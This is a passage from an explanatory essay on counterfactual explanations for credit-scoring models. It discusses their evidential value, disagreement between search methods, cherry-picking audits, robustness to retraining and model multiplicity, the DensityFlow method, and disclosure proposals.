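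Warren and colleagues found that people have more trouble understanding explanations that change a continuous quantity than ones that change a category. This is a problem for the standard example, a higher income, and for the search methods. In Panagiotou and colleagues' tests on the Adult data, DiCE rarely changed a category, so most of its explanations were of the harder kind. A lender could describe a number in words, such as "a medium income", but the applicant would then lose the exact figure she needs for planning.

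Computed metrics can't replace such tests, since Liedeker and colleagues found in 2026 that the metrics correlate only weakly with people's ratings. But ratings also have limits, since players in the Alien Zoo gave similar answers however much they had learned.

There is least evidence on whether explanations help people act successfully. The Alien Zoo comes closest to testing this, because players used the explanations to get better results from a model, but their choices had no side effects and the model never changed. In the *GAM Coach* study, nobody had to carry out the plan they chose. None of these studies followed real applicants who had been refused a loan to see whether they made the suggested change, how much money or effort it took, and whether the lender then approved them.

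## Can the explanation be relied on as evidence?

Suppose an applicant suspects that a lender refused her a loan because she is a woman. The lender tells her that she would have been approved with an income of £35,000. Even if an expert reruns the model and confirms this, neither she nor a court will yet know whether her sex counted against her.

### What one counterfactual proves

If changing only an applicant's income would have reversed the refusal, the refusal depended on her income, given everything else about her. Other changes might also have reversed it. A regulator can infer even less, because one decision reveals little about how the lender treats women in general.

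A counterfactual that leaves the applicant's sex unchanged doesn't prove that the lender's model ignored it, as with race in the law-school test. One that changes her sex proves that the decision depended on it only if the search penalises every change, as Wachter and colleagues' distance function does. DiCE's default random sampling doesn't, so it may change her sex even when the other changes are enough to get the loan approved. An expert should therefore restore the original sex, keep the other changes and run the model again. If the model then refuses the loan, sex affected its decision on the altered application.

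### Ten methods, ten answers

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much an organisation can influence an explanation by choosing the search method. They used 40 tabular datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. They explained 200 cases per model with ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a method that explains decisions with if-then rules, producing 192,000 explanations in total.

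In one example from the Adult data, the model predicts a low income for a 26-year-old widow. One method found no counterfactual. Some of the others changed her race or sex, while two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. An organisation that wanted to hide its model's use of race or sex could give her a true explanation that mentioned only capital gains.

An organisation choosing among the ten methods could keep a given feature out of the explanation 99.6 per cent of the time on average. It had less freedom to include a feature, because only 62 per cent of features for the random forests and 63 per cent for the neural networks appeared in at least one method's counterfactual for the same person.

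The 99.6 per cent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a feature counts as avoidable unless every method changes it, and a counterfactual that changes one feature out of 14 already avoids the other 13. The study shows that an organisation can almost always give a true explanation without mentioning a particular feature. But the count includes features that the model barely uses, so it doesn't measure how often an explanation left out a sensitive feature that had affected the decision.

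Brughmans and colleagues stress that these disagreements don't make any of the counterfactuals wrong. A doctor and a patient want the same outcome and may benefit from seeing several. But a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the bank chooses which counterfactual to show.

### What an auditor can check

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as showing a counterfactual that isn't the best one under the provider's own ranking rule. In the paper's example, Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She does both and gets the loan, but never learns that being a man would also have been enough. That explanation involves only one change, and Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes.

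The researchers tested whether an auditor could notice this. They used the Adult data, a random forest and DiCE's random search, and simulated a provider that secretly avoided changes to sex, marital status and relationship. The auditor had the code, the model and the random seeds, which fix the program's random choices. When the provider claimed to select the closest counterfactual, the auditor found discrepancies within ten cases. When the provider claimed to select the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found none in the first ten cases, and found eight only when it checked 100. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so the second rule gives the provider more freedom to apply a hidden preference.

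An auditor without the seeds has much less evidence to work with. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds of the model and the search, and compared 100 pairs of runs with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer features on average, so an auditor who looked only at quality scores could easily have preferred them.

Someone who has only the explanations can rarely prove anything. An exception is when a lender claims that its model is a simple weighted sum. If one applicant's explanation recommends a higher income and another's recommends a lower one, with no other changes, the explanations can't both come from the same weighted sum.

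An auditor who reproduces every explanation still can't be sure that the provider disclosed everything. The provider may have tried many settings and reported only the one whose results it liked. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) also reports research showing that someone can build a model so that its counterfactuals mislead an auditor.

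### Similar applicants, different advice

Explanations can also be inconsistent when nobody is hiding anything. The neural network that approves loans of up to £10,000 and of £17,000 or more would reject two otherwise identical applicants who ask for £13,400 and £13,600. The closest approved loan is £10,000 for the first and £17,000 for the second, so the lender would advise the first to borrow less and the second to borrow more.

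In this example, an exact solver would give the same contradictory advice. Gradient-based search adds further inconsistencies because it can stop at local minima. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) notes that this kind of search can produce radically different explanations for very similar inputs. Jiang and colleagues report a proof that methods returning a single counterfactual can't always avoid such differences. Returning a varied set helps, since both applicants would then see both loan amounts.

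Some differences between the explanations given to similar people are appropriate. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) concludes that whether an explanation should stay the same or change after a slight change in the input depends on the use case. Different advice to a man and a woman with nearly identical loan applications is therefore not enough for a court to find discrimination, because the cause may be a small difference in the loans they asked for.

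### Equally accurate models

A lender can often train several models that are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. Suppose it has two, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least zero:

- Model A: 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1
- Model B: 0.02 × income − 0.20 × debt

An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £4,000 scores −0.2 under both models, A and B. With the MAD-weighted distance used earlier, the closest counterfactual for A is an income of £35,000, and for B it is a debt of £3,000. If she makes either change alone, the other model still refuses her with a score of −0.1. Each explanation is accurate evidence about one model, but neither establishes what would make a person in her position creditworthy.

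*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, by Pawelczyk, Kasneci and Broelemann, who worked for the credit agency SCHUFA, was among the first papers to study whether a counterfactual for one model remains valid under another. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper found that such a counterfactual is quite likely to fail. Plausible counterfactuals remained valid more often, but far from always, and required larger changes.

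### After retraining

Suppose the applicant spends a year raising her income to £35,000, as the explanation advised. In the meantime the lender retrains its model, the new one requires £36,000, and the lender refuses her again. Unless it had promised by contract to honour the old figure, she may have no remedy. The explanation is still good evidence about the first refusal, but it was poor advice on how to get a loan later.

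Retraining a model with slightly different data, other settings or just a new random seed can make a counterfactual explanation invalid. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) considers it reasonable to want counterfactuals that survive such modest changes, though none can survive arbitrarily large ones. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) cites evidence that counterfactuals from leading methods tend not to survive retraining. A lender may also have to change its model when customers exercise their right to have their data deleted, which can undermine explanations given to other customers.

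Jiang and colleagues list 35 methods that try to make counterfactuals more robust:

| Problem | Methods |
|---|---|
| The model changes, for example through retraining | 18 |
| Equally accurate models disagree | 3 |
| People carry out the advice only approximately | 9 |
| Similar people get different advice | 5 |

Eighteen of the methods have some formal guarantee, though some of these guarantees hold only with a certain probability or only for linear models. Most of the papers compared their method with at most two other robust methods, and none tested the explanations on users.

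A common remedy is to look for counterfactuals further past the decision boundary, where the model is more confident. The lender might tell the applicant to aim for £37,000, which would still have been enough after the retraining in the example. That figure is safer advice, but it is worse evidence about the original decision because it is more than that decision required. The lender could give her both figures and explain which one the original decision required and which one is the safer target.

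### Searching where the data are dense

Models with similar accuracy tend to disagree most where there are few past customers, because mistakes there hardly affect their accuracy. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, therefore steer counterfactuals towards regions with many real cases. Their method, DensityFlow, trains two networks in alternation. For a loan, it would work like this:

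1. Scatter random points across the space of possible applications, one for every five real customers. Train the first network to sort all the points into "approved", "refused" and "random".
2. Subtract the network's raw output for "random" from its output for "approved". Ideally, the result rises and falls with the logarithm of the density of approved customers. In a region with 90 approved customers and 10 random points it would be about log 9, or 2.2. With one approved customer and 10 random points it would be about −2.3.
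3. Train a second network that assigns a direction and a speed to every point. A refused application moves along these directions for a fixed time, and the place where it stops is the counterfactual.
4. Run the lender's real models on these end points, and adjust the first network until it matches their joint verdict there. This step needs only the models' predictions.

The second network learns by minimising this sum:

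prediction loss + λ1 × squared speed added up along the path + λ2 × shortfall in density at the end point

The first term rewards approval, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalises stopping where approved customers are rare.

Tan and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on seven classifiers, including a random forest, a neural network and two kinds of boosted trees. The table shows how often, on average, a classifier gave a counterfactual the desired decision. The middle columns show results for versions of DensityFlow without the density term and without step 4.

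| Dataset | DensityFlow | No density term | No step 4 | Best of four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| COMPAS | 72.9% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 75.7% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
| Blood | 66.2% | 49.5% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

The density term helps on every dataset. DensityFlow also made the smallest changes of any method on Adult, with an average straight-line distance of 1.60, compared with 1.92 for the next best. On the other three datasets, at least one other method made smaller changes.

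The full method was tested on the same seven classifiers it had used, so its results don't show how well a counterfactual would hold up under a model that doesn't exist yet. The version without step 4 is a better guide to that, but it beat the best rival by only 1.5 percentage points on Adult and about 2 on Blood. The comparison also puts the rivals at a disadvantage, since some of them were designed for a single model or need access to its internals. However, seven classifiers of different types probably disagree more than successive versions of one lender's model would.

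Even with the full method, a classifier rejected the counterfactual about a quarter of the time on COMPAS and HELOC, and a third of the time on Blood. The researchers also warn that some legitimate cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from certain groups. An applicant from such a group could be advised to resemble the majority when a smaller change would be enough.

### What the answers give away

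Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactuals protect trade secrets and other people's data. That is reasonable for a single counterfactual, but many together disclose a good deal. In the two-feature loan model, the decision boundary is a straight line, so two exact counterfactuals are enough to draw it. A modern model would require far more counterfactuals.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that recipients could use this information to copy a proprietary model or game it. It also distinguishes artificial counterfactuals from those taken directly from a dataset, which may be other customers' records. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on copying models and on the privacy of people in the data.

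The 2017 proposal allowed companies to limit the number of counterfactuals, but a limit for each applicant doesn't stop applicants from pooling the ones they receive. Although pooling threatens trade secrets, it can also help to hold lenders to account. Hinns and colleagues mention it as a way for customers or journalists to look for manipulation.

### What would make the evidence stronger

A lender's explanations would be more credible if the lender disclosed its search method and fixed it before seeing any results. It would have to specify the distance function, the features that may change, the rule for breaking ties and the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues would also have it specify the amount of computation, preferably in search steps, because a time limit gives different results on a faster computer. An exact solver would remove the need for seeds, but someone would still have to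 choose the distance function. Hinns and colleagues therefore want sectors such as banking to agree on common standards, so that a lender can't pick whichever reasonable-looking method makes it look good.

The lender would also have to archive the model, as the 2017 proposal suggested, along with the software that prepared the data for it.

Generating several counterfactuals for each decision would leave organisations less room to disclose selectively, and the applicant wouldn't have to receive all of them. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that organisations give people one or a few explanations and document for a third party how they chose them. This would fit the Court of Justice's ruling, under which an authority or court can examine material that a company wants to keep secret. The third party could also change only the applicant's sex and run the archived model again, which would answer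 her question more directly than any search for counterfactuals. But this test would miss the effect of a feature that stands in for sex, such as occupation.
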